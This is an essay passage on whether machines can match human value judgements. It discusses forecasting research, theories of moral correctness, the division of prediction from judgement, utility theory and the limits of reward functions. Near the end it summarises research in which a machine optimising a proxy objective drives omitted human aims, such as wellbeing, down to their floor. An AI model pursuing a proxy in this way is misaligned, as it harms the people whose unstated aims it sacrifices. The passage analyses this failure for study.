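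Tetlock published the results in 2005. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only a little better than chance and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who knew many small things and distrusted grand theories, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that more sophisticated statistical models beat them all by a wide margin. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock was too hard on the experts. Caplan argued that the questions were difficult and that experts disagreed on them, so the results are weak evidence about the many things experts all know.

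Later work showed more clearly what people can do. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.5. The team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won. Training people in probability improved their forecasts, and so did letting them work together and putting the best 2 per cent in teams of their own. "Human level" therefore depends a great deal on which humans a tester picks and how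 they have practised.

All these studies depend on knowing the eventual outcome. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examine a fault that testers can measure without that knowledge. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 per cent. The typical difference was 55 per cent. The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases. They agreed unanimously in only three cases on whether to send the offender to prison.

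Noise adds to error in a precise way. If bias is the average error and noise is the spread of the judgements around their own average (their standard deviation), then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds even if nobody knows the correct answer, because the disagreement between people's judgements puts a lower limit on their average error. The two directors valued a job at 20,000 and 60,000. If there is one correct figure, their average squared error is smallest when that figure is 40,000, and even then each of them is wrong by 20,000.

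A machine that always gives the same answer to the same case has no noise. This is an advantage, but it does not show that the answers are good, because a machine that values every job at 1 is also perfectly consistent.

### Where the human record stops

Nearly all of this evidence compares people's judgements with an outcome that somebody fixed in advance. Burgess asked his psychiatrists who would break parole, and Tetlock asked whether a government would fall. Neither question required a judgement about values, such as whether parole boards should care more about public safety or about giving prisoners another chance, or whether the government deserved to fall. The studies of noise don't use such an outcome, but they test consistency, and a group can agree on a bad set of aims.

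The record therefore gives good reason to use formulas to forecast how much closing a plant would save, and to distrust a director who values a job at 20,000 on Monday and 60,000 on Friday. But it gives no reason to think that a formula would find the right value for a job.

Dawes did apply equal weights to a choice of aims. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted more effective bullets, and critics feared these would cause worse injuries. Two psychologists, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, had ballistics experts rate the bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, while officials and citizens said how much each should count. The bullet that scored highest with equal weights stopped people more effectively than the standard one and injured them less. This didn't show that equal weights were right, because a bullet that was better on both counts would have won with almost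 any weights. In the plant example, closing is better for savings but worse for jobs, so the choice depends on the weights.

### What a value judgement could be scored against

To grade a machine's value judgement, a tester needs some idea of what would make it correct. Philosophers have defended at least three answers, and "matching humans" means something different under each: facts about value that hold whatever anyone thinks, the considered attitudes of the people affected, and the result of a fair procedure.

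Moral realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. On their view, slavery was wrong even where everybody approved of it, much as 17 was prime before anyone could count. A machine then matches human judgement if it gets at least as many of these facts right as people do, and its agreement with people is only indirect evidence of that. Suppose people answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly and a machine answers 95 per cent correctly, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The machine will agree with people only 77 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). A machine that copies every human answer will agree 100 per cent of the time, so a tester who scores agreement would choose it even though it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

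If realism is true, competence means getting the value facts right, but this is very hard to test because we have no instrument that detects value. Testers could start with cases that almost everyone is sure about, such as the wrongness of torture for fun, and check whether a machine's other verdicts fit with them. But people in slave-owning societies were sure of some terrible things. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution shaped our basic values by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they also matched any independent value facts. A machine that learned its values from us would have the same problem. Others, such as J. L. Mackie, deny that such facts exist, in which case neither people nor machines could get any right.

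The second answer is that a value judgement is correct if the people it affects would accept it once they knew the facts and had thought about them properly. A tester can partly measure this with deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups and answer again. A machine could try to predict the second set of answers from the first, and so could managers or politicians. The machine would match humans if it predicted people's considered views as well as other people can.

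This makes much of a fuzzy standard clear. It also makes the clinical studies relevant again, since they give reason to expect a formula to predict well wherever there are many past cases. In the plant example, predicting the board's number gave no assurance that the number was right. On this view, predicting the considered attitudes of everyone affected would, because those attitudes are what make a number right.

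But the tester has to decide whose attitudes count. Suppose that after a full discussion, 70 per cent of a firm's 3,000 shareholders favour closing a plant, but only 20 per cent of the 900 workers who would lose their jobs do. Counting everyone equally, 58 per cent favour closing, even though 80 per cent of the workers are against it. A recommendation to close would pass a test that counts everyone and fail one that counts only the workers, and forecasting attitudes can't settle which test to use. People can also think hard and still want something cruel, and a machine that predicted this perfectly would get full marks.

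The third answer is that a decision should be judged by how people reached it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished between procedures that aim at a result we can describe independently of the procedure and procedures that make their result fair. A criminal trial is meant to convict the guilty, so a fair trial can still reach the wrong verdict. A fair lottery has no correct winner other than the person whose number is drawn. Norman Daniels and James Sabin applied a procedural approach to rationing health care, where people disagree about whom to treat first. They asked whether the decision-makers published their reasons, relied on considerations that the people affected could accept as relevant, allowed appeals, and had someone to enforce these conditions.

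A tester would then inspect the process. A machine that predicted every jury's verdict would not have given anyone a trial. To match people, it would have to do its part of the procedure as well as they do, by hearing from everyone it should, giving its real reasons and changing its decision when an appeal succeeds. Many human committees would do badly on this test. Whether a machine may take part at all depends on the procedure, since some people would say that a defendant is owed a hearing before other human beings. The weakness of this approach is that deciding what makes a procedure fair is itself a value judgement, and a procedure most people consider fair can still produce a result they find appalling.

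The same machine can be right, wrong or neither, depending on which of these answers we accept. Suppose it values a job at 30,000 and so recommends closing the plant, because closing is better than shrinking whenever a job is worth less than 37,500. Suppose also that a job is really worth 50,000, that the people affected would settle on 30,000 after careful discussion, and that nobody has consulted them. Then the machine is wrong about the value facts and right about the considered attitudes, and on the procedural view its figure has no authority until those people have been heard. A manager who said 50,000 would be right on the first view and wrong on the second, and would have no more authority than the machine on the third.

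A claim that a machine has matched people on a value-laden choice therefore depends on one of these answers, even if nobody has said which. The MYCIN trial came closest to the second, but it used specialists' attitudes rather than patients'.

Whichever answer is right, Moor's test of justifications lets a reviewer reject one that gets the savings wrong, ignores the suppliers or treats two identical plants differently. But the test doesn't settle the matter, because two directors can both pass that review and still put different values on a job. Moor saw this difficulty as most extreme for our basic goals. He thought there were no further values to judge them by, and he left decisions about those goals to people.

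## The view that machines should predict and people should set the aims

Moor would have let computers make almost any decision they proved able to make well, as long as people kept control of the basic goals. Economists later proposed a similar division of labour, because they thought machines had become good at prediction but could not work out what outcomes are worth. Both versions depend on separating facts from values. Herbert Simon, who announced with Newell in 1958 that machines could think, had already made that separation for administrators in *Administrative Behavior* (1947).

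### Simon's factual and value premises

Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from factual premises, about how things are, and value premises, about how they ought to be. His definitions, quoted in Simonsen's *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, don't depend on how sure anyone is, so a wild guess about next year's rainfall is a factual premise and the firmest conviction that cruelty is wrong is a value premise. In one of Simon's examples, a park foreman can have his crew cut grass, plant, mend roads or clean up. The foreman's choice depends on factual premises about what each job costs and how much it improves the park, and on a value premise about whether neat lawns matter more than smooth roads.

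Ordinary orders mix aims with factual claims. Simon analysed a passage from a US Army manual that told infantry to achieve surprise by concealing the time and place of an attack. He found only one real command in it, to attack successfully. The rest consisted of factual claims that attacks succeed only with surprise and that concealment produces surprise. An officer who learns that concealment won't help in his case can therefore drop it without rejecting his superiors' aim. Simon thought that evidence could disprove a factual premise but never an ultimate aim, so a decision can be correct only relative to the aims behind it.

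Simon wanted democratic institutions to answer for the value premises and experts to have more freedom over the factual ones. But he knew that most aims inside an organisation are also means to something else. For example, a foreman's crew may treat neat lawns as the goal, while the council wants them only because they make the town pleasant, and the council could be wrong that they do. Simon separated factual and value claims to see who should answer for each, but according to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), he looked for arrangements that bring both into the same deliberation.

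### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that because machine learning has made prediction cheap, people will use more predictions, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. Demand for judgement therefore rises, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. In radiology, for instance, they consider a report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge how bad it would be to operate on a harmless mass or to leave a cancer alone. They don't assume that this person will be a radiologist, since another doctor may be better placed to judge. Human judgement could therefore become more valuable while particular experts lose their jobs.

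Better prediction does not make every kind of judgement more valuable, though. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a model in which judgement means noticing something nobody described in advance that changes what an outcome is worth. In an invented example, a company can keep its present product for a payoff of 10 or launch a new one that yields 14 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. Both are equally likely, so launching averages 7 and the company keeps its present product. If a director notices that a successful launch would also bring work to a struggling town, which she values at 8, success is worth 22 and the average rises to 11, so the company should launch. If she notices instead that success would ruin an old partner, which she values at minus 8, success is worth only 6, but the decision stays the same because the company already wasn't going to launch.

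Suppose the company now has a perfect forecast of demand. When the forecast is for strong demand, launching already beats staying put by 14 to 10, so noticing the benefit to the town doesn't change the decision. Noticing the harm to the partner does, because it lowers the payoff from launching to 6. Better prediction has made it less useful to spot hidden benefits and more useful to spot hidden harms. For someone equally good at spotting both, better prediction raises the value of judgement only if the drop from the safe payoff to the bad one is more than twice the rise from the safe payoff to the good one. Here the drop is 10 and the rise is 4, so judgement becomes more valuable. Many strategic decisions are probably like this, because a lost war or a bankruptcy is so much worse than carrying on as before. But when there is little to lose and a lot to gain, better prediction makes judgement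 less valuable in this model.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay on war

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2022) that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into four parts, which military writers call the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. Machine learning improves the orient stage, in which a force works out what its information means. It works well in business because firms have plenty of good data and fairly settled aims. Georgia Tech's account of the article gives the example of Rio Tinto, a mining company whose self-driving trucks follow predictable routes and need people mainly when something blocks the road.

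War tends to take away both advantages. Major wars are rare, enemies hide and deceive, and generals, politicians and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. In their earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data is available and how clearly people can state what they want:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Logistics and administration: machines can take over | Targeting: automation is risky |
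| **Difficult judgement** | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracies have already kept the records and settled the goals. In targeting, the goal may be clear, but a weapon with poor data can hit civilians or its own side. In intelligence and planning, sensors supply more data than anyone can read, but the mission may change and make much of it irrelevant, and people have to notice when that happens. Strategy and command lack both sufficient data and agreement on goals.

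An enemy can also move a task from one class to another. Supplying an army along a safe road is routine, but once the enemy starts attacking the road, old traffic records become a poor guide and somebody has to decide how many drivers' lives a delivery is worth. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on the American missile defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas objected that the programme's software would depend on assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software realistically beforehand.

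When people can state their judgement in advance, one commander can apply it to thousands of cases. Rules of engagement, for example, give a force its objectives and the limits on how it may pursue them. Judgement that can't be set out beforehand is left to the people on the spot. The American general Charles Krulak called them "strategic corporals" because what a junior soldier does in a village can have political consequences far away. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that such soldiers will have to question a system's data as well as decide what to do with its predictions. They also expect enemies to attack judgement by spreading disinformation and dividing allies, so wars fought with AI may drag on, though many people expect AI to speed them up.

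Their argument is less convincing when they apply it to the war in Ukraine. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their article in The National Interest, treats the leaders' aims, resolve and tolerance of risk as matters of judgement and adds that "only humans can provide the answers". But only Volodymyr Zelenskyy had to make a value judgement about how long he would hold out. Everyone else had to predict it, and the article notes that almost everyone got the balance between Russia and Ukraine wrong. Whether Ukraine should give up territory for peace is a better example of a question that no forecast can settle.

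The classification is also partly a judgement about what machines could do at the time. Lindsay supports it with a list of conditions for successful machine learning, including that the task should not depend on common sense and wide background knowledge. Language models have made that condition less restrictive. Other conditions, such as clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly, are still hard to meet in war. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up fighting, the problem will change even faster.

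### Moor's rule and the maxims he rejected

Moor arrived at his rule after finding counterexamples to three others. The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told them which shoe to put on first would make life worse, however well it chose. But Moor thought that if a computer's medical decisions would save many lives, this could outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves. The second is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor rejected this because sparing people dangerous or tedious work could be worth some loss of competence.

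The third, that computers should never make decisions people can't override, seemed to him the most reasonable. He answered it by imagining that computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and that accidents rise sharply whenever a person takes over. It could then be right to stop people from taking over.

In each case Moor asked which arrangement would better serve our goals, so he needed some goals to start from. His rule is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. He had in mind goals such as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. A computer free to change these might promote the welfare of computers at our expense.

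Moor thought there are no further values to judge these goals by. If he was right, nobody can show that people choose them more competently than computers would. The case for leaving the choice to people then has to be that the goals are ours and we want computers to work for them.

Moor didn't expect the rule to limit computers much, because people's basic goals stay fairly constant. He was more worried about responsibility. A computer can cause harm, but nobody can sue it, so people have to keep asking what evidence shows it is competent and why it serves our values better than a person would. He feared economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

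### Priorities in every serious trade-off

Moor's rule may forbid far more than he thought, because almost every serious decision sets a priority between basic goals. His own example was driverless cars, and choosing their speed is one such decision. Suppose the cars in a city make 100 million trips a year, and that driving more slowly would add three minutes to each trip and prevent five deaths. The delays would total 5 million hours, or a million hours for each life saved, which is more than the roughly 700,000 hours in an 80-year life. People can reasonably disagree about whether the slower speed is worth it. But any choice of speed sets a priority between saving lives and saving people's time, so a computer that made the choice would break Moor's rule.

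On a looser reading, the rule covers only general rankings, such as the principle that life matters more than convenience. The computer would then be allowed to choose the speed, but it would also be allowed to decide whether to close a plant or accept a ceasefire, because these decisions also leave the general rankings unchanged and settle only how much of one good to give up for another. Moor needs a distinction between setting a priority and applying it, which he doesn't provide.

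Defenders of this view can separate the two roles by having people decide how to trade one aim against another and letting the machine apply that decision. If a city council decides that preventing a death is worth up to 500,000 hours of delay, self-driving cars can calculate when a slower speed would cause more delay than that per death prevented. The council can change the figure next year, even if no passenger can override a car in traffic. This works for driving because the same trade-off comes up millions of times. But a government can hardly fix in advance how many casualties it would accept to defend an ally, and it can't simply adjust the figure after the war. The acceptable number depends on what the government has promised, why the war began and what the ally has done since.

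So people would have to judge such cases one at a time, but their attention is limited. In the 2018 model of Agrawal and colleagues, this limit leads a person to leave some decisions to the machine. If the kinds of decision in which her judgement matters most become more common, she does best to focus on fewer kinds and leave more kinds to the machine. Human judgement can therefore be needed more often even as people oversee a narrower range of decisions.

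### Values in the forecasts and the options

Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgement also determines what to predict, and the people who make that early choice are often engineers.

Even when everyone agrees on what a machine should predict, its designers may have to trade how often it reports good news against how reliable those reports are. Imagine a system that shows a commander which roads are clear. On one setting it marks 80 out of 100 roads as clear and is wrong about eight of them. On another it marks 40 as clear and is wrong about one. The better setting depends on how much worse it is to drive into an ambush than to miss a chance to advance. The commander should make that judgement, but an engineer may have made it months earlier without realising that it was a judgement about values.

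The options a system lists can have the same effect. A commander who receives three plans for capturing a town may choose carefully among them and never consider negotiating. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, adds that systems designed to lighten people's mental load can also encourage them to leave judgement to the machine. The commander may then be even less likely to look for options the system left out.

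The economists can fairly reply that all of this is judgement in their sense, so it supports their claim that judgement is becoming more important. But this changes the practical advice. If people are to set the aims, they have to help choose what the system predicts, how cautious its recommendations are and which options it compares, because those choices have already been made by the time a commander sees the finished recommendation.

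### Aims that people discover along the way

People can state their aims and leave machines to find the means only if they know their aims at the start. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials mostly don't. They can't say in general how much they value low inflation against low unemployment, but they can choose between two particular policies, and they find out how much of each they want by choosing.

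Governments do this in war too. In 1950 an American-led United Nations force went to Korea to drive back an invasion from the north. After its landing at Inchon succeeded, American leaders adopted the larger aim of uniting the country. Then China entered the war, and they eventually settled for an aim close to the original one. They were partly responding to new forecasts of what they could achieve, but they were also finding out how much they would sacrifice for a united Korea. It is hard to see how they could have told a machine that in June, when the war began.

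Lindsay also thinks that war aims are ambiguous, contested and evolving, and concludes that war is a poor fit for machines. But this is also a problem for dividing the work between people who set the aims and machines that predict. An official who spends a month drafting a ceasefire may discover that she is unwilling to give up certain villages. She may never discover this if a machine writes the draft and she only reads it.

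Defenders can reply that people can revise their aims repeatedly. The machine works out what follows from each version, and people change whatever aims led to results they dislike. An official who can compare twenty draft ceasefires in an afternoon may learn more about what she wants than one who spends a month on a single draft. This is plausible as long as the drafts show her what she would care about. If she never mentioned the villages and the machine leaves them off the map, more drafts won't help her.

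### Models that propose aims

When the economists developed their argument, a typical AI system took an image or a set of records and returned a label or a probability. Someone who asks a language model about a ceasefire can now get a list of the aims at stake, a proposal about which matters most and an argument for it. Lindsay argued in 2023 that language models also work by statistical prediction, so they still automate only part of a decision. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, he says, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you dislike getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one.

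But a language model that knows you are walking to a job interview can recommend the umbrella and explain why. The advice may come from predicting words, but it does the job the economists assign to judgement, which is to weigh wet clothes against the small nuisance of carrying an umbrella. The economists also define prediction as using information you have to produce information you don't have, and that includes making a good guess about what someone values. So even if machines only ever predict, they might still help with value judgements.

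Some defenders of this view concede that machines could take over some judgement. Agrawal and colleagues point out that whenever a person overrules a machine because of a hidden drawback, the machine gets another example to learn from, and with enough examples prediction could replace that piece of judgement. They think privacy will limit this, as will workers who sabotage the training to avoid being replaced. Georgia Tech reports that Lindsay also asks when we will automate judgement and whether parts of it can't be automated. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quotes the computer scientist David Parkes as saying that consequences come from decisions rather than predictions. This gives organisations a reason to want machines that do more than predict.

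The defenders' best reply is that proposing aims is different from setting them. Ministers have always had advisers who told them what to care about, but the aims are still the minister's if she accepts them, could have refused them and has to answer for them. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) makes a similar case to the US military for systems that keep people responsible and show them how uncertain the results are. This reply doesn't depend on machines being bad at judgement, so better machines won't refute it. But defenders who rely on it give up the economists' assumption that only people can do the judging, and keep only Moor's claim that people should have the final say.

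It also requires the minister to actually use that final say. If she adopts the model's priorities every time because they are well argued, she still has the power to set the aims but has stopped using it. She could guard against this by writing down her own priorities before she reads the model's. If she then changed her mind, she would at least know which argument had persuaded her and could defend it to the people affected by the decision.

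## Can aims be written as a single numerical function?

A machine ranking thousands of options for a minister needs her aims in a more exact form than a written list of priorities. The usual choice is a utility function, which gives each outcome one number. The best reason to think that such a function can represent values like fairness and honour, though many people doubt it, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that if someone's preferences meet four conditions, she already chooses as if she were maximising a utility function, whatever she cares about.

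### The utility theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, each of which gives the possible outcomes some probability. (A sure outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1.) The four conditions are:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
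- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with a choice between two coin flips. Both give chocolate on tails, but the first gives an apple on heads and the second gives a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the first flip.

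Anyone who meets all four conditions has a utility function, and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability). The proof also shows how to find the utilities. Suppose that for one of the directors the best outcome is saving 40 million with no jobs lost, and the worst is saving nothing and losing all 900 jobs. We can give these utilities of 1 and 0. We then ask her to imagine a gamble between the two, and to say what chance of the best outcome would make it as good as shrinking the plant. If she answers 70 per cent, shrinking has a utility of 0.7, and if she answers 60 per cent to the same question about closing the plant, closing has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose a buyer may take over the plant and bring about the best outcome, but the worst will follow if the sale falls through. She should try to sell, rather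 than shrink the plant, if the chance of success is above 70 per cent. A machine could apply her answers to a thousand such offers.

The machine would still have got the 0.7 from her. The theorem turns someone's existing preferences into numbers, so the function records a value judgement rather than making one. The director who values a job at 20,000, the one who values it at 60,000, and a director who enjoys putting people out of work can all meet the four conditions.

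The scale of the numbers is also arbitrary. We could have used 0 and 100 for the worst and best outcomes, or 5 and 6, and her choices would be the same. So a utility of 0.7 doesn't mean that shrinking is 70 per cent as good as the best outcome, and we can't use it to tell whether she cares more about the plant than another director does.

The conditions apply to people as well as machines, and there are arguments for accepting them. Someone who prefers shrinking to closing, closing to doing nothing, and doing nothing to shrinking would pay a little for each swap and could end up where she started with less money. Independence is more controversial because people often violate it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that most people would take a sure 3,000 over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but would take a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second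 choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so independence requires the same preference in each. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from their behaviour in pursuing them, so such choices may be mistakes. But some people may value certainty itself, and then the function would misdescribe them. Completeness is also disputed because it rules out goals that cannot be compared, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

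### Weighting several aims

Asking the director about every possible outcome would take too long. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa showed analysts how to build a utility function from smaller pieces. In the simplest version, the analyst scores an option on each aim separately and adds up the scores:

u(x) = Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is what the option achieves on aim i, uᵢ converts that to a scale from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is that aim's weight. The weights add up to 1.

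Putting a price on each job is a simple case of this formula. Suppose a director values each job at 40,000, so keeping all 900 is worth 36 million, and the largest possible saving is worth 40 million. The weights are then 0.47 for jobs (36 divided by 76) and 0.53 for savings. Closing scores 0.53 and shrinking scores 0.55, so she should vote to shrink. If the largest possible saving were 80 million, the weight on jobs would drop to 0.31, even though she values each job the same as before. An analyst who asks how important jobs are compared with money will therefore get a meaningless answer unless the question specifies how many jobs and how much money.

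Adding the scores works only if the person cares about the chances of success on each aim separately, and not about how the results combine. Suppose the firm has two plants in the same town and wants to keep both. If one closes, many of its workers can move to the other, but if both close, the town collapses. A director gives a utility of 1 to keeping both, 0.8 to keeping either one and 0 to keeping neither. She has two plans to choose from. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both plants stay open or both close. In the second, it decides which one closes. Each plant has a 50 per cent chance of surviving under either plan, so the additive formula must give the two plans the same score, whatever the weights. But the first plan is worth 0.5 to her and the second 0.8.

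She still has a utility function, but it needs a term for the combination. If a and b are 1 when a plant is open and 0 when it is closed, then u = 0.8a + 0.8b − 0.6ab gives the right answers. The number of such terms can grow quickly as aims are added. With ten aims that an option either meets or doesn't, the additive formula needs ten weights, but there are 1,024 combinations, and each might need its own judgement. A hiring panel that adds up marks on a score sheet can likewise miss how qualities combine.

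### What a reward can express

A utility function for whole outcomes is awkward for a machine that acts one step at a time. In reinforcement learning, the machine instead receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns to behave in the way that brings the highest expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising such a total.

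Bowling and colleagues worked out when this is true. The four conditions above already ensure that some reward exists, because each step can earn the change it makes to the utility of everything so far. But working that out may require remembering the whole history. The standard kind of reward, which they call a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step. The utility of a history then has to take the form

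u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t is a step, h is everything that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the rest counts. This adds a fifth condition. Putting the same step in front of two futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). It can weaken the preference or remove it, but never reverse it.

Keeping a promise violates this condition. A government should prefer helping country A to helping country B if it has promised to defend A, and the reverse if it has promised to defend B. The right choice depends on the earlier promise, so no reward based only on the latest act can be right in both cases. The designer can fix this by including the promise in the description of every later step.

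*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. If the robot knows only its position, no standard reward makes all four ways of doing this better than every other way of moving. A smaller example from the paper shows why. A robot goes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and the designer wants it to press each colour once. The reward can depend on the room and the button, but not on what the robot pressed earlier. Red–blue and blue–red together therefore earn the same total as red–red and blue–blue together, because each pair uses all four rewards once. So the two good sequences cannot both score higher than the two bad ones. As with the two plants, the designer wants a combination, but the reward can only add up the parts.

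Abel and colleagues picked tasks at random in small artificial environments, defining each task as a set of acceptable ways to behave. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the machine will operate before choosing its reward.

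A robot that remembers which button it pressed first can learn the two-room task from an ordinary reward, so the limit comes from ignoring the past, not from using numbers. The same limit applies to a firm that pays a fixed bonus for each action, whatever the employee did earlier. It can't use those bonuses alone to reward doing one of each action.

### Limits and absolute priorities

Memory does not solve every problem. Suppose the board wants to save as much as possible while keeping expected job losses to 500 or fewer. It must shrink the plant rather than close it, because closing it would eliminate 900 jobs. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a regulator will forbid any change. A plan to close now has expected losses of 450 jobs, which is within the limit. Its expected savings are 20 million, compared with 5 million for a plan to shrink, so the board should plan to close.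 The chance of a ban has reversed the board's preference, which breaks independence, so no utility function can represent the rule. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case, and *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that many biological goals are requirements to meet some minimum and, for the same reason, cannot fit a single reward.

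The example also gives the board a reason to reconsider its rule. If the regulator allows the closure, 900 people will lose their jobs, a loss the board thought unacceptable when it was certain. The board could instead refuse every plan that has any chance of eliminating more than 500 jobs.

Aims with this sort of absolute priority violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that no gain could justify any increase in its probability. It proves that, if the other conditions hold, two numbers can represent such preferences but one cannot. The machine first compares the chances of avoiding the terrible outcome and looks at everything else only to break ties. A government that treated nuclear war this way would have to give up any benefit, however large, to avoid a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk. The paper accepts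 that aims nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice.

A machine may be able to use an aim that doesn't fit a standard reward if the aim is written in another form. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out when standard rewards can express goals that involve several objectives, risk, or what a machine could do as well as what it does. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list eleven ways of writing goals, including rules about the order of events and small programs that produce rewards. By their count, eight can express things that a standard reward cannot. They note that standard rewards are popular partly because they make planning easy.

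### What happens when an aim is left out

A function can have the right form and still omit something that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective is a proxy for what a person wants and includes only some of her aims. In their model, she always prefers more of each aim, but the aims compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level.

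They give the example of a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the machine only about revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With a starting point and a floor of zero chosen for illustration, the results look like this:

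| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Machine's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the machine improves things by using spare resources and putting more into aims that had too little. Then it takes too much from diversity and wellbeing, and people end up worse off than at the start, although the machine's score has risen throughout. Designers who checked early would have thought the proxy was working well.

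Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted aim ends up at its floor. The resulting loss can be limited. In the table the floor is zero, so people lose less than a quarter of their starting utility. The loss can be arbitrarily large only if the floors are low enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for what people lose. If an extra unit of revenue always made up for a lost unit of wellbeing, for instance, the machine could keep exchanging one for the other without making anyone worse off. Most people probably don't value things this way, because wellbeing matters more as it gets scarcer.

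The result also assumes that the machine pursues its proxy as far as it can, that nobody changes its instructions, and that the omitted aims use up resources without helping with the stated ones. The last assumption often fails. A firm that needs healthy workers will protect their health to some extent even if it cares only about profit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who updates the proxy at regular intervals can benefit from the machine's work, at least in theory.

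Telling a machine how much is enough could also help. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, notes that in some branches of AI a goal is a state that the machine either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips, rather than a quantity to maximise. A machine that stops when it has enough paper clips leaves more resources for everything else, but it may never stop if it is trying to be as certain as possible that it has enough.

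This proof doesn't assume that the optimiser is a machine, so it also covers a manager whose bonus depends only on savings. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time but has no penalty for getting slower. She earns the most rewards by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up again. People usually have other aims that stop them from going so far, but a machine has them only if somebody supplies them or it learns them.

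### Learning the aim

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are, rather than pursue a fixed objective. He proposed that the machine treat people's behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

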